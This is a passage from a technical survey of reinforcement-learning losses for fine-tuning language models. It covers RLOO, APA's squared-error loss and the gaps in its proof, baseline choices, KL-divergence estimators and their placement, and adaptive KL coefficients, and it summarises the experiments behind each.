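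### RLOO: a plain policy gradient with a group baseline

Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO), an estimator from 2019, avoids both the value network and the normaliser by not fitting a target at all. For $G$ responses from the current policy, its loss is

$$L_{\text{RLOO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r(x,y_j)\right)\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

RLOO computes each response's baseline as the mean reward of the other responses in its group, which keeps the gradient unbiased. For rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the baseline is 1/3 for a correct response and 2/3 for a wrong one, so the advantages are 0.667 and −0.667. These are always $G/(G-1)$ times the advantages under the ordinary group mean, where $G$ is the number of responses in the group. RLOO does not use clipping or divide by the standard deviation, and it includes any KL penalty in the reward.

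*Kimi k1.5* notes that the gradient of Moonshot's loss resembles a policy gradient with a mean-reward baseline. The loss also adds a squared penalty, but as in APA, this penalty has zero gradient at the first step on new responses, so that step points in the same direction as an RLOO step without a KL penalty. The two methods differ only when the trainer takes further steps on the same responses, or when the responses came from an earlier version of the model.

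The choice between them therefore depends mainly on infrastructure. With fresh responses and one gradient step per batch, RLOO with a KL penalty updates the policy on average as a squared loss does, without needing to estimate a normaliser. The squared loss is better suited to reused or delayed responses, because RLOO would need importance ratios to remain correct and does not itself pull the policy back.

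## What the squared-error losses provably converge to

Squared-error losses suit training on reused or delayed responses only if they converge to the intended target. Zhu and colleagues prove that APA's loss is lowest at its target policy, but the proof holds only if the normaliser is exactly 1. Later papers worked out what such a loss converges to when the normaliser is missing or wrong, and under what conditions fresh samples correct the error.

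### APA's theorem and the gap in its proof

Theorem 1 covers a single round, in which the sampling policy and its advantages stay fixed. If the target $\pi^*$ is realisable, meaning that some setting of the model's weights produces it exactly, then any policy that minimises the expected APA loss equals $\pi^*$ for every state and token that the sampling policy can produce.

A second part bounds the expected loss of $\hat\theta$, the weights that minimise the loss on a batch of $n$ tokens. It assumes that no token's probability falls below $B_1$ under the trained or initial policy, that no advantage is larger than $B_2$ in size, and that log-probabilities change by at most $k$ times any change in the weights. With $d$ weights, confined to a ball of radius 1, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\zeta$:

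$$L_{\text{APA}}(\hat\theta) \;\le\; C\,k\,\big(B_2/\lambda - \log B_1\big)^2\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(nk/\zeta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. (The published statement leaves out the division by λ, but the proof includes it.)

The proof has four steps:

1. Choose the weights that produce $\pi^*$, which exist by assumption.
2. Substitute $\log\pi^* = \log\pi_{\text{init}} + A/\lambda$ into the loss. Every squared term is then zero.
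3. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so every minimiser must have zero loss and must match $\pi^*$ on every token the sampling policy can produce.
4. For the second part, show that the loss on a batch is close to the expected loss for all weights at once. The lowest batch loss is zero, because the target achieves it.

The error is in step 2. The exact target satisfies $\log\pi^* = \log\pi_{\text{init}} + A/\lambda - \log Z$, so its loss is the average of $(\log Z)^2$. In the first round, $Z$ is the average of $e^{A/\lambda}$ under a policy whose advantages average to zero. By Jensen's inequality (the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average), $Z$ is greater than 1 unless every advantage is zero, so the loss is positive and the proof fails in the first round.

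The size of the error depends on λ. In the wedding example, the first-round advantages are 0.25 and −0.25, so $Z$ is 1.03 at λ = 1 but 6.1 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.1, the loss would be zero only if "wedding" had a probability of $0.5 \times e^{2.5}$, or 609%. The exact target has a loss of 3.3 at this λ.

Step 4 also assumes that the minimum loss is zero, so the bound needs an extra term for the lowest loss that any policy can reach. Even with that term, the bound is not very informative about language models, because each round in the Pythia runs contained at most 8,192 tokens, while even the two trained layers have millions of weights.

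### The policy that one full fit reaches

Sakhi and colleagues derived the true optimum for losses of this kind, treating the whole response as one action and using the sampling policy as the reference. Their result also applies to APA's first round in the wedding example, where each completion is one action and the sampling policy is still the initial policy.

Let $\rho(y)$ be the fitted policy's probability for a response divided by the sampling policy's. Minimising the expected squared error, subject to the probabilities summing to one, gives

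$$\log\rho(y) + \nu\,\rho(y) = \frac{A(y)}{\lambda},$$

where the multiplier $\nu$ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. The term $\nu\rho$ appears because the loss is in logarithms. Its derivative with respect to $\rho$ contains a factor of $1/\rho$, and multiplying through by $\rho$ moves that factor onto the multiplier. The exact target satisfies $\log\rho = A/\lambda - \log Z$ instead, which subtracts the same amount from every response.

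For positive $\nu$, the solution is $\rho = W(\nu e^{A/\lambda})/\nu$, where the Lambert function $W(x)$ is the number $w$ that satisfies $we^w = x$. $W(x)$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is small but grows only logarithmically when $x$ is large. When a response's advantage is very high, its probability therefore grows roughly linearly with $A/\lambda$ rather than exponentially.

Subtracting one response's equation from another's shows what the multiplier does:

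$$\log\frac{\rho(y_1)}{\rho(y_2)} = \frac{A(y_1)-A(y_2)}{\lambda} - \nu\,\big[\rho(y_1)-\rho(y_2)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the change in log-odds that an exponential target would make. A positive $\nu$ reduces it and a negative $\nu$ increases it. In the wedding example, $\nu$ is positive:

| λ | $Z$ | $\nu$ | P(wedding), one full fit | P(wedding), exact target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
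| 1 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 0.96 | 96.2% | 99.3% |

At λ = 0.1, "party" keeps 3.8% of the probability instead of 0.7%. Sakhi and colleagues call this implicit pessimism, because the policy puts less probability on responses that happened to score well in a finite batch. They argue that this pessimism explains why training without importance ratios works on old data.

### How the baseline changes the target

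Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes the policy that minimizes a squared-error loss on data from a fixed policy, whereas in an ordinary policy gradient it changes only the noise in the gradient estimate. The multiplier is positive if the average of $e^{A/\lambda}$ over the sampling policy's responses is more than 1, zero if it is exactly 1, and negative if it is less.

If the baseline is the mean reward, the advantages average to zero, so the multiplier is positive by Jensen's inequality and Moonshot's loss is conservative. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) had used the Lambert function to analyse this baseline three months earlier. In its simulations at λ = 0.05, with success rates between 1% and 20%, the error came mainly from a systematic mismatch in the targets for correct responses.

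With the exact mean as the baseline and λ = 0.05, the equation above gives a target success rate of 90% for a prompt that the sampling policy solves 10% of the time, and 38% for one that it solves 1% of the time. The exact target is above 99.99% for both. The mean baseline's target is therefore most conservative on hard prompts, where a round may depend on very few successes.

The log-mean-exp baseline in OAPL would give a multiplier of zero if it were computed over all possible responses. With a finite group, $e^{A/\lambda}$ averages exactly 1 within each group. But the loss depends on each response's average advantage across groups, and by Jensen's inequality the exponentials of these averages have a mean below 1. This makes the multiplier negative, which Sakhi and colleagues call the unstable regime. They show that a small change in $A/\lambda$ changes $\rho$ by $\rho/(1+\nu\rho)$ times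 as much, and the denominator can approach zero when the multiplier $\nu$ is negative.

The table applies the theory to a prompt that the sampling policy answers correctly half the time, with rewards of 1 and 0, groups of four and λ = 0.1. The last row is a baseline that Sakhi and colleagues propose.

| Baseline | $\nu$ | Share of wrong responses in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Exact normaliser | 0 | 0.005% |
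| Log-mean-exp of the group | −0.08 | 0.018% |
| Mean of the group | 1.55 | 1.1% |
| Mean of the group minus λ | 2.10 | 2.8% |

Here the log-mean-exp baseline leaves about four times as many wrong responses as the exact target, despite its negative multiplier. Each response's baseline includes its own reward, which narrows the average advantage gap between correct and wrong responses from 1 to 0.85. An exponential target built from these narrower advantages would leave 0.021% wrong responses. The regime is aggressive compared with that target, but not with the exact one.

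The warning about sensitivity is better supported. At a 50% success rate the denominator is 0.85, which causes no problem, but at 10% the denominator reaches zero before the probabilities sum to one, so the equation has no solution in its stable range.

### The shifted mean and its tests

To make the multiplier reliably positive, Sakhi and colleagues subtract λ from the group's mean reward:

$$\hat A_i = r_i - \bar r + \lambda.$$

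The advantages then average λ, and the paper proves that this makes $\nu$ at least 1. Since $W(e^u)$ is convex in $u$ and $u = A/\lambda$ averages 1, $W(e^u)$ must average at least $W(e) = 1$, so normalising the policy requires $\nu$ to be at least 1. The method needs no second λ for the baseline.

They compared this baseline with OAPL's by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. Each of four GPUs handled one prompt with four responses of up to 4,096 tokens. In the first experiment, they fixed the policy lag (how many updates the sampling policy is behind the trained one) at 32 and set λ to 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. With the shifted mean, training was stable at all three values. With OAPL's baseline, entropy collapsed and accuracy fell when λ was small.

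The second experiment used lags of 32, 128 and 256 updates. The shifted mean kept entropy reasonable and reached higher accuracy on held-out problems. With OAPL's baseline, entropy either collapsed or grew erratically, depending on the lag.

These results favour a mean-based baseline over the log-mean-exp, but they are weak evidence about the effect of the shift, because the comparison did not include the plain mean. At λ = 0.001, the two means give almost the same advantages. For a group with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, these are 0.501 and −0.499 with the shifted mean and 0.5 and −0.5 with the plain mean. With OAPL's baseline at that λ, nearly all the training signal comes from wrong responses, as the earlier example showed.

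The comparison also used one λ for both OAPL's baseline and its loss, whereas Ritter and colleagues used 1 in the baseline and 0.001 in the loss. Ritter and colleagues report effective training with lags of more than 400 gradient steps. Sakhi and colleagues' analysis can explain that success too, because with λ = 1 in the baseline, the log-mean-exp is close enough to the mean reward to make the multiplier positive. The collapse in Sakhi and colleagues' experiments is therefore evidence against OAPL's original derivation, but not against the version that Ritter and colleagues ran.

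### Why fresh samples restore the exact target

The Lambert target is the result of fitting one fixed sampling distribution completely. If the trainer keeps drawing new responses, an error in the normaliser can cancel out. Zhang shows that an error of $\varepsilon$ in $\lambda\log Z$ changes the gradient by

$$\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

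The gradient of a log-probability is called the score, so the error multiplies the average score. If the sampling and trained policies are the same, that average is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

In the wedding example at λ = 0.1, the first fit stops at 96.2%. Over responses from the original 50:50 policy, the average score for the logit of "wedding" is 0.5 − 0.962 = −0.462, so leaving out $\log Z = 1.81$ removes a push of 0.84 that would have moved the policy to 99.3%. Once the trainer samples from the 96.2% policy, the average score is zero, and leaving out $\log Z$ no longer changes the average update. Training can settle only where the log-ratio minus $A/\lambda$ is the same for both completions. Because the advantages always differ by 0.5, this happens at odds of $e^5$, or 99.3%.

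The repair works if the trainer takes small steps and resamples often. If every round fitted the APA loss completely, the probability of "wedding" would go from 50% to 96.2%, then to 99.6%, and then back to 52%. Near the target, "wedding" has an advantage of almost zero, so without a normaliser the loss is lowest when the probability of "wedding" is back at its initial 50%. By then, "party" is too rare in the data to counteract this. The number of gradient steps per batch therefore affects both where APA ends up and how fast it gets there.

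A fixed reference policy is also necessary. If the sampling policy is the reference, as in OAPL and Moonshot's loss, the target moves every round and the changes compound. A*-PO meets both conditions because it uses a fixed reference and fresh responses. Sakhi and colleagues discuss A*-PO together with OAPL, but their analysis assumes that the data come from the reference policy, which fits OAPL much better than A*-PO.

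Dividing each response's loss by its length breaks the cancellation even on fresh data. Zhang shows that the baseline's error multiplies the gradient of the average of 1/length, which is generally not zero. Too high a baseline pushes the policy towards longer responses, and too low a baseline pushes it towards shorter ones. If the normaliser is exact, dividing by length doesn't change the target.

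### Token-level targets and whole-response targets

Even an exact fit at every token may not give the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty over whole responses. Zhang multiplies the token-level targets together and finds

$$\pi_{\text{tok}}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-V(x)}{\lambda} - \sum_t \log Z(s_t)\Big).$$

The whole-response target has one normaliser for the prompt, while this product has one for every state the response passes through. The two agree only if the logarithms of the per-state normalisers add up to the same total for every response to the prompt.

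Turner's third completion shows the difference. Suppose the initial policy continues with "wedding" or "party" equally often, and follows "party" with "at Chuck E. Cheese" 10% of the time. The rewards are 1 for "wedding", 0.5 for "party" alone and 2 for "party at Chuck E. Cheese", and λ is 0.5.

| Policy | P("party" comes first) | P(Chuck E. Cheese) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 50% | 5% |
| Token-level target, first round | 33% | 23% |
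| Token-level target, after repeated rounds | 74% | 51% |
| Whole-response target | 52% | 36% |

In the first round, completions that begin with "party" average only 0.65, so the token-level target makes "party" less likely, although the best completion begins with it. As the policy learns the better continuation, the advantage of "party" rises. If the initial policy remains the reference, the token-level target then overshoots the whole-response target, because the advantage includes the reward of the later tokens but not the KL penalty for making them more likely.

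The two targets would agree if the loss used a different value for each state:

$$F(s) = \lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\mid s\big].$$

This soft value gives extra weight to good continuations that are rare. After "party" it is 1.03, while the ordinary value is 0.65. Using the change in $F$ as the advantage reproduces the table's last row exactly. But the loss requires $F$ at every point in the text, and APA's value network predicts the ordinary average instead.

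### APA's distance and KL divergence

An appendix to the APA paper offers another reason to trust the loss. When the sampling policy is close to the trained one, the loss approximates

$$D(\pi_\theta,\pi^*) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi^*(a)}\right)^2,$$

and Zhu and colleagues state that this is always at least as large as the KL divergence of the trained policy from the target. A policy of (0.999, 0.001) with a target of (0.5, 0.5) is a counterexample: $D$ is 0.517 and the KL divergence is 0.685.

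The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality but omits a square. The inequality gives $D \ge \text{KL}^2$, so the KL divergence can be as large as $\sqrt{D}$. For example, if $D = 0.01$, the divergence is at most 0.1.

When two policies are close together, the KL divergence is about half of $D$, so the original claim holds. The counterexample is a nearly deterministic policy with an evenly spread target, which is the case that matters for mode collapse. The appendix also describes $D$ as an f-divergence, a family that includes KL. But f-divergences require a convex function, and $x\log^2 x$ is not convex for $x$ below about 0.37, so $D$ may not have the family's standard properties.

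### Outputs missing from the data

Theorem 1 does not cover tokens that the sampling policy never produces, and real batches omit almost everything it could produce. Zhang works out what a perfect fit to the observed responses determines. With an exact normaliser, it determines their probabilities. If one response is missing, its probability is the remainder, but if two or more are missing, only their total probability is determined. With a normaliser fitted to the data, a perfect fit determines only the ratios between the observed responses' probabilities, so the solution is not unique if even one response is missing.

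Zhu and colleagues found that APA's performance dropped significantly when they trained models with 125 million and 1 billion parameters on a fixed set of dialogues. In the same experiments, AWR did better than implicit language Q-learning, a method designed for fixed data. They attribute APA's drop to the mismatch between the text in the dataset and the text the trained policy produces. The missing normaliser may also have contributed, because its effect cancels only on fresh samples.

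### Guarantees for training on old data

In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) asked which updates leave the optimal policy unchanged when the data come from another policy. They considered updates that multiply each response's score by a weight and an advantage, with a baseline that depends only on the prompt. Without a KL penalty, the weight at the optimum must be the whole-response importance ratio, up to a constant for each prompt. With a penalty, either the weight must meet this condition or the baseline at the optimum must equal $\lambda\log Z$.

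The baseline described earlier, the average of $r - \lambda\ell_\theta$, meets this condition. At the optimum, $r - \lambda\ell_\theta$ is the same for every response, so every advantage is zero whichever policy generated the data. Moonshot's baseline, the plain mean reward, generally does not meet the condition on old data.

The argument requires that the policy's choices fully determine the next state, which is true of plain text but not of tools with random outputs. In Zhang's example, the policy has only one possible action, and a fair coin then decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. Every policy earns 0.5 on average, but at λ = 1 the value of $\lambda\log Z$ is 0.62, because the whole-response target is calculated as if training could make the better outcome more likely.

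Cao and colleagues also bound how far the policy that best fits $n$ prompts falls short of the optimum. Measured as reward minus the KL penalty, and with probability at least $1-\zeta$, the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$(B+H)\,\sqrt{\frac{1+\Gamma}{n}\,\log\frac{M}{\zeta}}\,.$$

Here $H$ is the number of tokens, each with a reward of at most 1. $B$ bounds the size of λ times a response's log-ratio, and $M$ is the number of candidate policies, one of which must be the optimum. $\Gamma$ measures how far any candidate can be from the sampling policy, using chi-squared divergence at every token position. The guarantee therefore requires data that cover every candidate policy, including bad ones.

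This requirement is severe for text. Each state is the entire text so far, so the divergence near the end of a response is essentially the variance of the whole-response importance ratio. In the earlier example of 10,000 tokens with log-ratios of ±0.05, that variance is about $e^{25}$, or 72 billion. The loss avoids multiplying gradients by this ratio, but the guarantee still depends on it.

A small reduction in the baseline weakens the requirement. Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ is equivalent to adding a supervised fine-tuning loss on the sampled responses with weight $\delta$, which keeps the policy near the data. Cao and colleagues prove that the trained policy's shortfall relative to any policy the data cover well still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, even if the data cover other policies badly.

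Their $\delta$ also shrinks as the dataset grows, and is 0.00375 with 10,000 prompts and four responses each. Sakhi and colleagues derived a similar adjustment in a different way, but their shift of λ does not depend on the amount of data. The proof by Cao and colleagues assumes that if two policies are in the set, so is any policy whose response probabilities are proportional to a weighted geometric mean of theirs. The policies that a fixed language model architecture can represent may not satisfy this assumption. Both theorems also describe the exact minimiser of the loss rather than the policy that gradient descent finds.

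## Measuring and limiting the distance from the initial policy

Computing the exact KL divergence between two language models is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible response. Training code instead estimates it from samples, and the choice of estimator affects both the logged value and the penalty applied to the policy.

### Estimating KL from samples

For a token sampled from the trained policy, let $u$ be its reference probability divided by its trained probability. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, compared three estimators in a blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), and their names have stuck:

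$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

$k_1$ replaces the average in the definition of KL with a single sample. It is unbiased, but it is negative whenever the sampled token has become less likely. $k_2$ is never negative but is biased. $k_3$ adds $u-1$ to $k_1$. Because $u-1$ averages zero under the trained policy, $k_3$ is unbiased, and it is also never negative. The table shows the three estimates for each of four made-up tokens.

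| Reference probability | Trained probability | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.223 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.916 | 0.420 | 0.316 |
| 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.303 | 2.651 | 6.697 |
| Average | | −0.379 | 0.775 | 1.761 |

The average of $k_1$ is negative, which no true divergence can be, and a single token supplies 95% of the $k_3$ total.

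Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of one $k_1$ sample was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. Measuring the divergence to within 10% would therefore take about 40,000 samples with $k_1$ and about 200 with $k_3$. The bias of $k_2$ was 0.2%. With a true KL of 0.5, the bias of $k_2$ rose to 25%, and $k_1$ was only slightly noisier than $k_3$.

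Schulman concluded that $k_3$ appears strictly better than $k_2$, but the advantage of $k_3$ over $k_1$ can disappear once a policy has suppressed something it used to produce. In the earlier example, where the probabilities of two responses go from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, $k_1$ and $k_3$ both have the correct mean of 0.368, with standard deviations of 0.66 and 0.67 respectively. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which averages over the whole next-token distribution at each position instead of using only the sampled token.

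According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy being scored, so stale data biases the estimates. If the two responses in the example were sampled from the initial policy instead, $k_3$ would average 1.27, which matches neither the divergence of 0.368 nor the divergence of 0.511 in the other direction.

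Interpreting a logged KL value also requires knowing whether it is per token or per response. A seemingly small 0.15 nats per token adds up to 150 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens.

### Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO for RLHF usually subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss and differentiates it. The two are not interchangeable. The policy affects average KL in two ways, through the responses it samples and through the log-ratio of each response, so for any estimator $k$

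$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta].$$

Putting $k$ in the loss gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation doesn't go through the sampling step, while putting it in the reward gives only the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived the expected gradient of each estimator when it is in the loss. The gradient of $k_1$ averages to zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. Using $k_2$ gives the correct gradient, even though $k_2$ is a biased estimate of the divergence. Using $k_3$ gives the gradient of the forward divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$.

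The table shows the average pull on the more likely response's logit when the two responses have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A positive value means a pull back towards the initial 50:50 split. The last column gives the training results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

| Estimator | Place | Pull | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | 0.198 (correct) | Stable |
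| $k_1$ | Loss | 0 | Unstable |
| $k_2$ | Loss | 0.198 (correct) | Not tested |
| $k_3$ | Reward | −0.202 | Collapse |
| $k_3$ | Loss | 0.400 | Stable |

Putting $k_3$ in the reward pushes the policy further from the initial policy. The rare response has a $k_3$ of 2.39 and the common one 0.14, so the penalty mainly reduces the probability of the response that training has already made too rare.

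Standard GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss, which makes the pull about twice the correct size here and more than ten times too large when the split reaches 99 to 1. GRPO's penalty is therefore closer to the forward penalty discussed earlier, which leaves more probability on lower-reward responses. But nearly all of the pull comes from samples of the rare response, and most batches contain none.

Tang and Munos call the regularising effect of $k_3$ incidental. The term $u-1$ is added only to reduce noise, and multiplying it by any constant leaves the KL estimate unbiased. But the gradient scales with that constant, so the constant sets the strength of the penalty.

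How much it matters whether one uses $k_3$ in the loss or the correct KL gradient depends on how far the policy is from its reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a weak penalty, the two methods gave similar rewards at each level of KL. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, so the policy started far from its reference. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while $k_3$ in the loss reduced it only slightly.

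A loss that adds up a separate KL term for each token also ignores how each token affects the text that follows, where the policy may be much further from the reference. The full gradient multiplies each token's score by the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones. Including the later log-ratios reduced the divergence faster in the imitation experiment. A $k_1$ penalty in the reward includes them automatically if the advantage estimate counts later rewards in full.

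The squared-error losses already contain a correct KL penalty. Expanding APA's square gave $\hat A\,\ell - \lambda\ell^2/2$, in which the second term subtracts λ times $k_2$. On fresh samples, this term gives the correct gradient for each token's KL, or for the whole response's KL in the whole-response losses.

### Experiments on placement

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with RLOO, using λ from 0.05 to 1. Using $k_1$ in the loss made training unstable at several settings, probably because it adds noise. Using $k_3$ in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every setting.

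Of the two stable choices, $k_1$ in the reward gave higher final accuracy than $k_3$ in the loss. With Qwen at λ = 0.05, the average relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. With Llama they were 16% and 4%. Using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, and this also beat $k_3$ in the loss alone.

Shah and colleagues recommend $k_1$ in the reward as the default. The instability results support this well, but the accuracy comparison is less clear. At the same λ, $k_3$ in the loss pulls harder on a policy that has narrowed, and raising λ lowered accuracy under both methods, so some of the accuracy gap could come from a stronger penalty rather than an incorrect one. Entropy was also lower with $k_1$ in the reward, so the recommendation may not hold when diversity is the main concern.

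For stale data, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO's KL term lacks an importance ratio. The sampling policy generated the tokens, while the penalty should average over the trained policy. Their correction is to use

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\;k_3$$

and differentiate the whole product. This changes the gradient even on fresh samples, where the ratio is 1. Differentiating the ratio supplies the missing second term, and in the two-response example the pulls of −0.202 and 0.400 add up to the correct 0.198. The correction applies to each token's KL. A correction for the whole response would need the product of all the ratios, with the enormous variance described earlier.

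In experiments with Qwen3-4B, the best variant peaked at 52.1% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 47.4% for *DAPO* and 40.6% for GRPO. That variant also changed the clipping and regularly updated the reference policy, so the result is weak evidence for the effect of the weighting alone.

### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early RLHF paper from OpenAI, found that runs with the same λ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. To make runs comparable, they let λ vary so as to hold the divergence near a chosen target:

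$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the current divergence is 9 and λ is 0.100. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip cuts to 0.2, so λ rises to 0.102. No step can change λ by more than 2%, so doubling it takes 35 steps and a tenfold increase takes 116.

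This slowness can cause reward to fall. If the policy drifts quickly to 30 nats while λ is 0.05, the average penalty is 1.5. That is already large relative to the rewards, which Ziegler and colleagues scaled to a standard deviation of 1 under the initial policy. If the divergence stays at 30 nats for another 116 steps, λ reaches 0.5 and the penalty reaches 15. Returning to the initial policy then improves the objective far more than keeping the reward does, so reward falls. λ starts to decrease only when the divergence is below the target, and it decreases as slowly as it rose. Zhu and colleagues attribute a mid-run drop in reward in one of their PPO runs to this sequence.

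A fixed λ inside a squared-error loss avoids the delay, because it pulls the policy towards the reference with constant weight from the first gradient step. However, the distance from the reference depends on both λ and the spread of the rewards, so fixing λ alone doesn't determine it.

Ouyang and colleagues tuned a fixed coefficient for InstructGPT and got the best human ratings at about 0.01 to 0.02. Ratings were poor at both 0 and 2.

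Newer controllers react faster. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a visual reasoning model, targets 0.15 nats per token and adjusts λ using the current error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. The accumulated error term can cause overshoot. With the published settings, if the divergence stayed at 0.25, λ would be growing by 28% per step after 50 steps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) drops the KL target and adjusts the coefficient according to the sign of its reward, because that reward comes from another model's training and has an unknown scale.

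*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives each response its own coefficient for the divergence penalty, $\lambda_0 - \hat A$, where $\hat A$ is the response's advantage. ADRPO therefore penalises divergence less for good responses and more for bad ones. For language models, it sets $\lambda_0$ to 0.04 and clips the advantage at ±0.04. GRPO's advantages are typically around 1 in size, so nearly every response hits the clip. In effect, above-average responses have no penalty and below-average ones have a coefficient of 0.08, double $\lambda_0$.

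On an audio reasoning benchmark, ADRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 68.6% to 76.0%, compared with 74.2% for GRPO. Fan and colleagues also trained two small text models against a learned reward model, and one of them reached five times the reward that GRPO did. That result is hard to interpret without a separate judge, because over-optimisation could also produce a higher reward. Like MARA, ADRPO makes over-optimisation more likely by weakening the penalty on high-scoring responses.

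### Whether to keep the penalty

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ in how they use the KL penalty. Shah and colleagues report that *DAPO* dropped it to let the model explore more freely and to save the memory a reference model needs. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, kept GRPO's $k_3$ term in the loss. *Scaling Up RL* kept a penalty but reset the reference when progress stalled. Zhang and colleagues replace the reference with the current policy at regular intervals, or whenever average KL passes a threshold, so that the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each stage of training without tying it to its first checkpoint.

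With an exact checker and fresh samples, the evidence favours a weak penalty or none. In Shah and colleagues' mathematics runs, lower values of the penalty coefficient λ gave higher accuracy, and on a code-reasoning task, training without a penalty did best. When they trained on responses 5 to 20 updates old, however, runs without a penalty became unstable, and a coefficient of only 0.005 stabilised them, provided the estimator was suitably placed. They also cite earlier work reporting that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty.

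With a learned reward model, the penalty also keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably. Ziegler and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for using it, and expected that optimising their sentiment reward without constraint would produce incoherent text. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty did no better than early stopping, which suggests early stopping as an alternative, but deciding when to stop requires a trustworthy outside measure of quality. Without such a measure, it is a mistake to drop the penalty in RLHF because reasoning recipes have dropped it.

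### Rehearsing the initial policy's correct answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, penalize divergence from the initial policy only on prompts that this policy nearly always solves. They identify these prompts before training by sampling eight responses to each prompt from the initial policy. On these prompts, they train the model only to reduce the divergence, using stored correct responses. On the rest, they use ordinary reinforcement learning with no penalty.

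With forward KL, the first part amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. A second version uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each of the two policies is from their average.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on the Bird benchmark, then tested it on Spider, another query benchmark, and on mathematics. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. For the single attempt, the model chose the most likely token at each step. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts each.

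| Method | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 1 attempt | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The clearest benefit of the two new methods is less forgetting. After training on queries, mathematics scores fell by 8 points with GRPO and 12 with reverse KL, but hardly fell with the new methods. The success rate within 16 attempts still fell with the new methods on both query benchmarks, though by less than with GRPO.

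Part of the gain comes from splitting the prompts. When the weight on the Jensen–Shannon penalty was cut from 0.2 to 0.01, single-attempt accuracy on Spider was still 76.4%, but success within 16 attempts fell from 84.1% to 80.8%, about the same as GRPO. The penalty therefore seems to preserve variety, while splitting the prompts seems to produce much of the single-attempt gain on Spider.

Applying both losses to every prompt raised 16-attempt success on Bird to 76.6%, above the initial model, but cut single-attempt accuracy to 57.4%. Li and colleagues recommend restricting the penalty to prompts solved in all eight attempts, which made up only 8% of the data. With this restriction, the model reached 61.4% in one attempt and 73.5% in 16.

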